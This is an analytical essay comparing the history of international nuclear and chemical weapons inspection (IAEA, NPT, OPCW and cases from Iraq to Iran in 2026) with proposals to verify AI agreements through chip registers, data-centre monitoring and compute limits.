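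The Board decides whether a country has broken its agreement, so a technical finding becomes a political decision. It can ask for explanations, demand access or call on the country to put things right. On 10 June 2026, for example, it adopted a resolution on Iran by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions (IAEA, 2026). It can also withdraw the agency's technical help. If it finds non-compliance, it reports the case to the UN Security Council.

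Only the UN Security Council can authorise force or order sanctions that bind all UN members, and each government then has to apply the sanctions at home. The Council's five permanent members are also the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons, and any of them can veto a resolution. Baruch had wanted to abolish the veto for atomic matters, but the system that states eventually built kept it for enforcement. A country with a protector among the five can therefore fail an inspection without facing UN sanctions, although other governments may still impose their own.

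### Who writes which rules

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only a few pages long and contains almost none of the rules that inspectors use. It obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards and leaves the method to the IAEA. The details come in several layers:

- **A safeguards agreement** between each country and the agency sets out the duties to keep accounts, report and admit inspectors. The standard text runs to more than a hundred paragraphs.
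- **Technical arrangements** attached to that agreement specify, plant by plant, where the operator measures material, which records inspectors see and how often they come.
- **The agency's own manuals** contain the significant quantities and detection times. The standard agreement refers to "significant quantities" but gives no numbers.

This arrangement lets specialists revise a measurement method without asking about 190 governments to amend the treaty. It also let the negotiators of 1968 agree on a principle and leave details, such as how to measure plutonium in a pipe, to an agency that had been carrying out inspections since the early 1960s. A new AI treaty would have no such agency unless governments created one first.

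The IAEA is also less of a central authority than it is reputed to be. Euratom in Europe and ABACC, a joint agency of Argentina and Brazil, run regional inspectorates that work alongside it (Hiroshima for Peace, *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*, 2024). Countries that export nuclear equipment coordinate on what they will sell. In the terms of the AI debate, inspection is mostly centralised in one body, while others control supply and impose penalties.

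The largest arsenals fell outside this system. The United States and Russia limited theirs through bilateral treaties, known as START, and checked each other without the IAEA. Wasil and colleagues report that under the first treaty, each side stationed inspectors around the clock at certain facilities in the other's territory, where they could examine any vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. The two countries did much of the remaining verification through satellites and data exchanges, and a joint commission settled disputes by consensus.

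Two rivals thus accepted closer inspection at some sites than most IAEA members experience. But the arrangement depended on both wanting it to continue. Russia stopped admitting American inspectors in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the last of the treaties, New START, six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026.

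## What nuclear inspection achieved and where it failed

Nine countries have nuclear weapons: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, the three that never joined it, and North Korea, which left. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there could be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and defenders of the treaty often begin by comparing his figure with today's. No country has built nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

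But Kennedy's figure is a poor baseline. He was describing a danger, and estimates of this kind mostly counted countries that could build a bomb, whether or not they wanted one. The CIA made a similar prediction about ten more countries after India's first test in 1974, according to an essay excerpted on the history website Bunk. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons since that test. South Africa later dismantled its bombs, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil in return for economic and security assistance. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), more countries had abandoned weapons programmes under the treaty than had begun them.

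Many governments had reasons unrelated to inspection for not building nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could rely on American nuclear protection. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan heavily to end secret weapons work, and both depended on it for defence. Sweden studied a bomb for some twenty years and decided that the money was better spent on conventional forces. Over time, governments that wanted the bomb also risked becoming international outcasts. An article in Defense One (2015) describes the treaty as one pillar of non-proliferation, alongside alliances, security guarantees and threats.

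### Estimates of the treaty's effect

Political scientists have tried to separate the treaty's effect from these other causes. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 quantitative studies. Six found that members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Researchers have few cases, and governments keep the start and end dates of their programmes secret, so reclassifying a handful of events can change a result.

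The main difficulty in measuring the treaty's effect is that governments choose whether to join, and more data would not solve this. A country with no interest in the bomb joins readily, so anyone who simply compares members with non-members will credit the treaty with restraint that would have existed anyway. Another country may want a bomb but join under pressure from allies, then find that it cannot cheat without being caught. In a third, a new government may regret its predecessor's decision to join but fear the alarm that expelling inspectors would cause. The treaty restrains the second and third countries but not the first, and the data look the same for all three.

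Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu partly addressed this problem in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, given its circumstances. They then matched pairs of country-years (one country in one year) that were very similar, except that one country had joined and the other had not. The estimated probability that a country was pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members.

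CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far but doesn't regard the question as settled. Researchers cannot observe how much a government wants the bomb, because governments that want it have every reason to hide this. But Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks suggest that such a hidden factor would have to be very strong to reverse their result. Even if they are right, their estimate covers the effect of the whole treaty, including the offer of civil technology and the threat of sanctions, so it doesn't show how much of the effect is due to inspectors.

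Jeffrey Kaplow's *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) suggests how inspectors might matter even in countries that never meant to cheat. He argues that governments look at the treaty's record to judge whether others will keep to it. In his statistical tests, members complied more when there had been few violations, and he finds the same reasoning in Japan's debates about whether to develop a bomb. This also means one conspicuous failure could weaken compliance in countries that had nothing to do with it.

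### What inspectors missed

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969. In the 1980s inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre, south of Baghdad, about twice a year, and found all the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared. They didn't know that Iraq was also secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at the same centre. At the time, the IAEA did not normally look for activities that a government had not reported.

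Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War gave inspectors new powers, because the UN Security Council made access to any site a condition of the ceasefire. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired into the air as inspectors photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment. The inspectors later uncovered a programme that had employed thousands of people, and over the next few years they destroyed or removed what was left of it. They left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes.

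Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, when the US government was claiming that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. On 7 March 2003, the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no sign of this. He also said that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States invaded thirteen days later. Its own investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. With broad rights of access, the inspectors had reached a more accurate conclusion in three months than American intelligence had, but their finding did not prevent the war.

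Inspectors had much less evidence to work with in Syria. In September 2007, Israel bombed a building in the eastern province of Deir el-Zour that it said was a secret reactor near completion. The IAEA had not known about the building. Syria levelled the site and claimed the building had been an ordinary military one. Inspectors were able to visit once, in 2008, and found traces of processed uranium. In 2011 the IAEA's Board found Syria in breach of its obligations and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action.

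Inspectors got their answers only after the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government opened the sites, and on 17 July 2026 it told the IAEA about another undeclared site. Inspectors found 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there, 55 of them in fuel rods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria’s past secret nuclear activities* (2026). *UAEA, Suriye'nin nükleer dosyasını kapattı*, in the Turkish newspaper Dünya, reports 8,808 rods. The IAEA treats 10 tonnes of natural uranium as a significant quantity, so Syria had hidden more than seven significant quantities.

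Reuters' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* reports that the IAEA also concluded that Syria had made the fuel itself. One related site was meant for "planned reprocessing activities", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel, so Syria seems to have planned all the main steps towards material for a bomb. Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reports that Israel and the United States had been watching one of the storage sites for two years. The Board closed the case in September 2026 without a dissenting vote.

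Iran and Libya hid programmes too. Wasil and colleagues recount that the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, exposed Iran's secret facilities in 2002. Libya admitted to a weapons programme in December 2003, after American and British intelligence had tracked a ship carrying centrifuge parts there. In all four countries, inspectors learned of the hidden work only after someone else had exposed it or a war had allowed them in. None of the four had accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, when it hid its programme. These cases are therefore strong evidence against the old system of inspection, but they provide little evidence of how well the stronger one detects secret work.

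### North Korea

In North Korea, inspectors found the first hard evidence themselves. The country joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let them in until 1992. It then declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and had obtained less than 100 grams. Because radioactive substances decay at known rates, laboratories could estimate from the inspectors' samples when the plutonium had been separated. The results pointed to several occasions over several years, so North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it admitted.

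The inspectors asked to see two sites where American satellite pictures suggested that North Korea had hidden the waste from this work. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. The Board reported the case to the Security Council, which urged North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea stayed in the treaty and shut down its reactor in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power stations. Inspectors remained to watch the reactor and about 8,000 used fuel rods.

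In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret, and the bargain collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced its withdrawal from the treaty the following month. It then extracted plutonium from the fuel rods the inspectors had been monitoring and tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006.

*The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (2026) counts this as a success for the inspectors, because they gathered the credible evidence of a violation that made UN action and the 1994 agreement possible, and because neither the treaty nor the agency was designed to enforce compliance. This is fair to the inspectors, though they also contributed to eight years of delay. It is less convincing as a defence of the treaty, which let North Korea acquire a reactor and skills as a member and then leave at three months' notice. The claim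 that no country has built a bomb under inspection is true of North Korea only because it left the treaty before testing one.

### Iran from 2003 to late 2026

In 2003 inspectors confirmed that Iran had hidden enrichment work for some 18 years. The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in 2006. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council ordered Iran to stop certain activities and imposed a series of sanctions when it did not. Russia and China voted for the sanctions.

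The sanctions helped to bring about the 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers. Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent, far below the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons, and had to give up most of its stock. The limits were meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for one bomb. Inspectors gained daily access to the main plants. In this rare case every stage had worked, from the inspectors' findings to the penalties and the settlement.

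The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. The first Trump administration argued that the agreement gave Iran too much and that its inspections were too weak. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60 per cent by 2021.

Inspection then collapsed in 2025 and 2026. The chronology below draws mainly on Grossi's report of 13 November 2026, as published in Persian by the Iranian news site Tabnak. The November 2025 votes are from Radio Farda (2025).

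| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | The Board finds Iran in non-compliance for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites |
| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel attacks Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States bombs three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stops its work and then withdraws its inspectors for their safety |
| 2 July 2025 | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation |
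| 9 September 2025 | Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agree in Cairo on how to resume inspections |
| Late September 2025 | The UN sanctions that the 2015 agreement had suspended return |
| 20 November 2025 | The Board demands information on the bombed sites and the uranium, by 19 votes to 3 with 12 abstentions. Iran ends the Cairo agreement |
| 28 February 2026 | A second war begins, with further strikes on nuclear sites |
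| September 2026 | The Board reports Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions |

The Cairo agreement seemed to help for a few months. Grossi told the Board in November 2025 that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites (IAEA (2025)). But since February 2026 they have been able to work only at the Bushehr power station, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. Iran has also declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, without telling the agency exactly where it is. France, Germany, Britain and the United States complained about this omission in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

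The most serious gap concerns Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kg of it before the first strikes, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That amount contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of such material within a month, but by December 2026 inspectors had not seen this stock for almost eighteen months. In its report of 13 November, the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material. Some of the uranium may be under rubble, and the agency's finding doesn't mean that Iran has moved it towards a bomb.

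Iran and four Western governments disagree about why inspectors have not returned. Iran's ambassador told the Board in September that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". The four governments replied that, according to the IAEA, no technical or safety reason prevented it. In November Iran, Russia and China said that inspections could resume fully only once the attacks and threats had ended.

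Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear programme, went further on 29 November, arguing that an agency that will not condemn the strikes has no right to demand access (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes on nuclear sites*, 2026). According to the text in Tabnak, Grossi had in fact told the Board that any attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates international law, though he did not name the attackers there. Iran reasonably fears that inspectors' findings would help its enemies choose targets. But its treaty obligations still apply, and other countries cannot simply trust its word about ten bombs' worth of uranium.

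The Board itself was slow to act. The IAEA's Statute required it to report the June 2025 finding to the Security Council, but it waited fifteen months to give Iran time to cooperate. Russia and China, which had supported sanctions twenty years earlier, voted against the referral, so the Arms Control Association thinks new action by the Council is unlikely. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Grossi appealed to the Council in October for immediate access. Five weeks later, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026), the Western powers were still accusing Iran of "stonewalling".

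Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, points out in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that until June 2025 the inspectors knew how much enriched uranium Iran had, and hardly anyone doubted their main findings, yet Iran was still bombed. The strikes damaged the enrichment plants, but they also left the outside world no longer knowing where the most dangerous material was.

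### Countries that the rules did not cover

Inspectors could not have prevented Israel, India and Pakistan from building their bombs, because those countries never agreed to have all their nuclear activities inspected. Israel probably had a weapon by 1967. American scientists visited its reactor at Dimona several times in the 1960s, under an arrangement between the two governments, but did not find the underground plant where Israel separated plutonium. Direct inspection by a powerful ally failed in much the same way as IAEA inspection did in Iraq.

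India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied on the understanding that its use would be peaceful. India described the test as a peaceful nuclear explosion. The main exporting countries responded by agreeing on common conditions for nuclear sales. Pakistan then built its own bomb with centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. India and Pakistan had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the spread of technology from Pakistan made inspection harder in countries that had.

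South Africa was also outside the treaty when it built six bombs. President F. W. de Klerk decided in 1989 to end the programme, and the country then began to dismantle them. It joined the treaty in 1991 and admitted inspectors before it had revealed that the weapons had existed. The inspectors compared the enrichment plant's operating records with the stock of highly enriched uranium. In 1993 de Klerk disclosed the programme, and the government gave the inspectors access to the former weapons sites and to people who had worked there. The inspectors found no sign that South Africa was holding anything back.

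This is probably the IAEA's best investigation, and it depended on a government that wanted to be believed. The same was true of Syria in 2026. Inspectors can reconstruct a secret programme in considerable detail when the country hands over its records, but a government that is still hiding a programme won't hand them over.

The five recognised nuclear powers are exempt by design, so they can make as many weapons as they like without breaking their agreements with the IAEA. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 in the mid-2020s, but mostly because Washington and Moscow cut their arsenals, both under bilateral treaties and on their own initiative.

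### A ban without exempt states

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) shows how a similar inspectorate works when the treaty has no privileged members. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids all 193 members to make, keep or use chemical weapons and obliges them to destroy any they have. States modelled the OPCW on the IAEA but gave it the right to carry out "challenge inspections" of any suspicious site at another member's request, with 12 hours' notice.

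OPCW inspectors watched the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, including the American and Russian stocks. The United States destroyed the last of its stock in July 2023. No other international body has verified the elimination of so many weapons, and the two largest military powers accepted the same inspections as everyone else. They had less to lose than they would by giving up nuclear weapons, because their armed forces no longer considered chemical weapons very useful.

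Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships had removed them all by mid-2014. Inspectors found gaps in the declaration. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and a joint panel of the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. Russia then used its veto to end the panel's mandate.

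The other members responded by giving the OPCW the power to say who had used chemical weapons in Syria, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Stronger measures needed the Security Council, where Russia protected its ally, as Wasil (2024) recounts in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*. Syria's new government is now working with the OPCW to dispose of what Assad had kept, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*. As with the reactor, it took a change of government to bring this about, after years of reports and resolutions had failed.

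In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons against Ukrainian soldiers, which Russia denies. Wasil notes that the OPCW did not officially investigate the alleged violations. Later that year, at Ukraine's request, the OPCW analysed samples and found CS, a tear gas that the Convention bans as a weapon of war, but it had no mandate to say who had used it. Russia is still a member of the OPCW, although Wasil writes that it lost its seat. It lost its place on the 41-member Executive Council in an election in November 2023, some months before the American accusation.

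Any member could have requested a challenge inspection in these cases, but by the mid-2020s no member had ever requested one in any country. Governments may have feared that the inspectors would find nothing, or that the accused country would request an inspection of them in return.

### Judging the inspectors

Akash Wasil, who also led the comparative study of security agreements, argues from the cases of Iran, Syria and Russia that inspectors give governments information they can trust, and that this is essential in a crisis. But enforcement depends on the great powers, any of which can leave an agreement or protect an ally. He expects decades of fairly good compliance to alternate with periods of tension. He thinks even a limited period of compliance can be worthwhile if it gives scientists time to make a technology safer.

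In November 2024 he could still write that the 2015 agreement with Iran had not completely dissolved, because other countries supported it. A year later the UN sanctions were back and the agreement was finished. This strengthens his point about the great powers and makes his hope of a gradual return to compliance look weaker.

Others rate the record much more highly. In 2005 the Carnegie Endowment wrote that the treaty had lived up to its promise and made all nations more secure. According to the article in Defense One, the IAEA's record compares well with that of national intelligence agencies whose budgets are hundreds of times larger. Iraq in 2003 strongly supports this, but in Syria intelligence services found the reactor and the inspectors did not. Belfield's claim that most assessments find the agency remarkably successful is easier to accept for its routine work than for its search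 for hidden programmes.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. If the inspectors' job is to detect violations, they succeeded in North Korea in 1992 and failed in Iraq in the 1980s. If success means that a country ends up without the bomb, inspection failed in North Korea and succeeded in Iraq, though the result in Iraq was largely due to a war. Neither measure includes the governments that never started a programme because they expected to be caught. Deterring them may be the largest benefit of inspection, but nobody can count them, and Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate is the closest substitute available.

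The IAEA has done best at checking what countries declare. No government in these cases secretly removed enough material for a bomb from a declared store while inspectors were visiting regularly. North Korea expelled the inspectors first, and inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium after an attack. The agency has been much weaker at finding what countries do not declare, except where a war or a new government gave inspectors access or, as in North Korea, samples contradicted the official account. The response always depended on other governments, which invaded Iraq in 2003 against the evidence, punished Iran after 2006, and did nothing effective about Syria.

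## Whether AI can be inspected as nuclear material is

Inspectors have been most successful at counting nuclear material that governments declare. They can count it because uranium and plutonium are physical substances that must be stored somewhere. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, so any plan for AI inspections must first specify what inspectors would examine. Under most proposals, they would inspect the chips used to train models, because chips are also physical objects. Under others, they would test the models or monitor the companies that make them.

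### Whether the comparison needs a close likeness

Scholars have objected to the nuclear comparison for years, and Hatz's review collects their reasons. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is hard to monitor because it is software. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. AI also changes quickly and unpredictably, and no event comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima has made governments agree on how dangerous it is.

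Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two cases are not closely alike. Some researchers borrow concepts from nuclear strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter each other from rushing to build superintelligence by threatening to attack the infrastructure it needs. Other researchers look to nuclear history for warnings, such as the failure of the American plan of 1946, or for evidence that governments once took radical proposals seriously. Finding out why a nuclear method would not work for AI is also useful.

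Her sample favours this conclusion, because she included only works that set out to draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and people who thought the comparison useless had little reason to write one. Her defence is also more useful to historians than to treaty drafters. The failure of 1946 can be a warning even if chips are nothing like uranium, but an inspection method has to work on the object being inspected.

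Ian Stewart (2023) raised a different objection in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that June. He accepted that the IAEA's safeguards give confidence that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. But he argued that states act together only once they agree that a threat is credible and what it consists of, and he thought nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. According to Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, Stewart also pointed to the dominance of private companies and the difficulty of safeguarding something intangible.

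Nuclear history partly supports him, since the IAEA gained its wider powers only after the discoveries in Iraq. But in 1946 both superpowers understood what an atomic bomb could do and still failed to agree, so a shared view of the danger is not enough to produce agreement. The incidents of 2026 established one path to harm, but not to anything close to the destruction of the world. Stewart's main objection is about whether states would agree to inspections. Whether inspectors would find anything is a separate question that depends on the properties of chips.

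### Chips and fissile material compared

| Property | Plutonium and enriched uranium | AI chips and models |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Few countries can produce them | About 20 million frontier chips exist, mostly in commercial use |
| Number of makers | 6 to 59 manufacturers for each controlled nuclear good | One to three companies at many steps of production |
| Detection from a distance | The material is radioactive, and the plants are often large | Chips give off no radiation, but large data centres are visible |
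| Traces of use | Particles and decay products remain, and laboratories can date them | A chip keeps no lasting mark of what it computed unless someone records it |
| Copying | Impossible | Anyone who has a trained model can copy it |

Chips look easier to control than nuclear goods when judged by the number of makers. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for them. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips use. Fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make the more advanced generations of chips in 2023, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

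AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that this concentration will not last. The commentary describes nuclear non-proliferation as an export cartel that works only while its members control something others cannot get without them. Chinese companies have strong reasons to learn to make advanced chips, and smugglers already bring American ones into China. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an American case of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At roughly $31,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips.

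A temporary advantage can still be worth having. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb was short and centrifuge designs leaked, yet controls on supply made a bomb harder to build. The commentary's other objection, that the value of AI rises gradually with its quality, is harder to answer. Even one old nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, but a country that cannot get the best chips may find a slightly weaker model good enough for most military and commercial purposes.

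Finding existing chips is difficult. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit. Smaller sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with intelligence services should be able to locate more.

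Nuclear plants can be hard to find too, as Iraq and Syria showed. Nuclear inspectors have a greater advantage in detecting past work, because samples of material can reveal it, as they did in North Korea. A chip looks the same whether it has trained a forbidden model or forecast the weather, so inspectors have to collect evidence while it is running or rely on its owner's records.

The biggest difference is that AI models can be copied. Nuclear accounting works because material that leaves one place is missing there, whereas a company still has its model after someone copies it. An inspector could compare the opening and closing stock and find nothing wrong. Sastry and colleagues made a detailed case in 2024 for governing AI through computing hardware but, in Hatz's summary, conceded that the release of trained weights, the numbers that make up a model, has no direct nuclear parallel and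 could undermine controls on hardware.

Many developers publish their models' weights on purpose. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, some small enough to run on a home computer. Gomes argues that restricting public models would drive users to unsupervised channels and hurt poorer countries, which can adapt a published model but cannot afford to train their own. Publication limits inspectors to acting before or during training, because they cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

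A chip is therefore more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it is a machine that can repeatedly make harmless or dangerous products. But inspectors can measure how far a centrifuge plant has enriched its uranium, and nobody can take a comparable measurement of an AI model. Hatz reports that Hickey (2024) drew a similar lesson from the 1987 American-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which is that inspection depends on being able to tell permitted systems from forbidden ones.

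### How inspectors would follow the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification through compute into three jobs for inspectors: tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and checking what all of them are doing.

Factories would give each new chip a unique number, and a register would record its movement through packaging and sale to an approved data centre. The IAEA tracks nuclear material from plant to plant in a similar way. If a factory refused to take part, governments could try to cut off its supply of equipment.

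Owners of chips already in use would declare them, and inspectors would check the declarations against sales records, electricity use, satellite pictures and information from whistleblowers. Many chips have changed owners without being recorded in any register, so the first inventory would be the least reliable part of the system. The IAEA faces a similar problem when a country with an old nuclear programme admits inspectors for the first time.

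Checks on use would take place mainly inside data centres. Inspectors would watch the equipment in person or through cameras, and instruments would measure power and network traffic. Operators would declare what they had run, and inspectors would rerun samples of that work to see whether the results matched.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that most of the suggested measures check how chips are used, while finding hidden chips gets less attention. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, as dangerous models come to need fewer of them. They are more confident about data centres already under inspection, because the operator can cut the power as a last resort. That is technically true, but their analysis leaves out politics. A government that has paid for a huge data centre will not readily switch it off because a foreign inspector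 is unsure what it is being used for.

### Which methods exist

Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated 20 hardware-related methods by how close they are to practical use. The table gives examples from each of his four levels. Where a method has several versions, the table shows the one closest to use.

| Readiness in April 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Visits to data centres, cloud companies' billing records, electricity monitoring, export controls |
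| Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registers, identity checks on cloud customers, locating chips by the delay of a signal |
| Plausible, but without a working prototype | Tamper-resistant meters on chips, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, built-in off-switches |
| An idea only | Training runs that cannot start until several governments have approved them cryptographically |

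Ansari finds that the methods treaties need most are the least mature. Inspectors can visit a data centre today, but visits take a lot of labour and do not show what happens between them. Cloud companies know how many chips a customer rents and for how long. In one set of tests, software used such records to recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but the operator was cooperating. Nobody has systematically tested the software against a deceptive operator.

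Locating chips by signal delay is one of the more promising methods still in development. A trusted server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge that only that chip can answer. No signal travels faster than light, so the time the answer takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. Several dozen servers around the world could narrow down its position, at an estimated cost of less than $1 million over several years. This would help enforce export controls, but it would not show what the chip is computing.

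Inspectors would like a meter on each chip to record its operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that do this, but they were designed for finding faults, and a determined owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If work began at the end of 2026, they would become common sometime between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034.

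Another approach is to record what passes in and out of a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes equipment that makes a time-stamped digital fingerprint of all this traffic. The operator would later have to show that the work it declared matches the fingerprints. This would give inspectors evidence that the operator had not run anything else, but they would need other methods to decide whether the declared work was allowed.

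Ansari thinks the equipment only needs to reveal tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, rather than make it impossible. This standard is sensible if inspectors can return quickly, but it gives less protection if a developer can finish a forbidden model and copy it elsewhere before they arrive.

In a 2023 study of nuclear arms control, Baker argued that verifying an AI treaty could become no harder than tasks nuclear inspectors had already managed, provided that verification focused on hardware and the methods were developed in advance. Three years later, much of that development is still to be done. Even existing laws have no independent technical check on compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose a systemic risk, but Ansari notes that regulators rely on the figures developers report.

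### The limits in one draft agreement

Scher and colleagues' draft gives exact numbers for what inspectors would enforce, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is a single step of arithmetic.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve it in writing, on site |
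| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, apart from authorised exceptions |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden, apart from authorised exceptions |
| Running a group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s | Only in a monitored facility |

The ban would start well below the amount of computation used to train today's most advanced models. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They would allow exceptions for work such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests.

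The limit of 16 chips backs up the limit on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private person would be affected, and training a large model on so few chips would take too long to be practical. The time is easy to calculate:

*training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)*

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second in the number format the draft uses. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data during training, so suppose each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of the maximum. A thousand chips would then take about 29 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, and sixteen chips would take about five years.

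Satellites alone could not enforce the draft. By the same calculation, a data centre with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites reliably detect, would reach the limit in less than three days. The agreement would depend mostly on the register and on finding existing chips through records and informants. The ring in the American case smuggled about five times as many chips as the 29-day example requires.

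### Why a fixed limit loses its force

The IAEA can use the same figure for plutonium for decades because the physics of a chain reaction does not change. But developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of about 3 each year. The highest estimates are near a factor of 60. The table shows what each rate would mean for a model that needs 10²⁴ operations when the agreement starts.

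| Time since the start | Operations needed if efficiency grows 3-fold a year | Time on 16 chips | Operations needed if efficiency grows 60-fold a year | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ | 5 years | 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10²³ | 20 months | 1.7 × 10²² | 1 month |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10²³ | 6–7 months | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 12 hours |

At the slower rate, a developer could train such a model without anyone's approval after a little over four years, and at the faster rate, after less than 14 months. The same limit on operations would then no longer prevent the same abilities.

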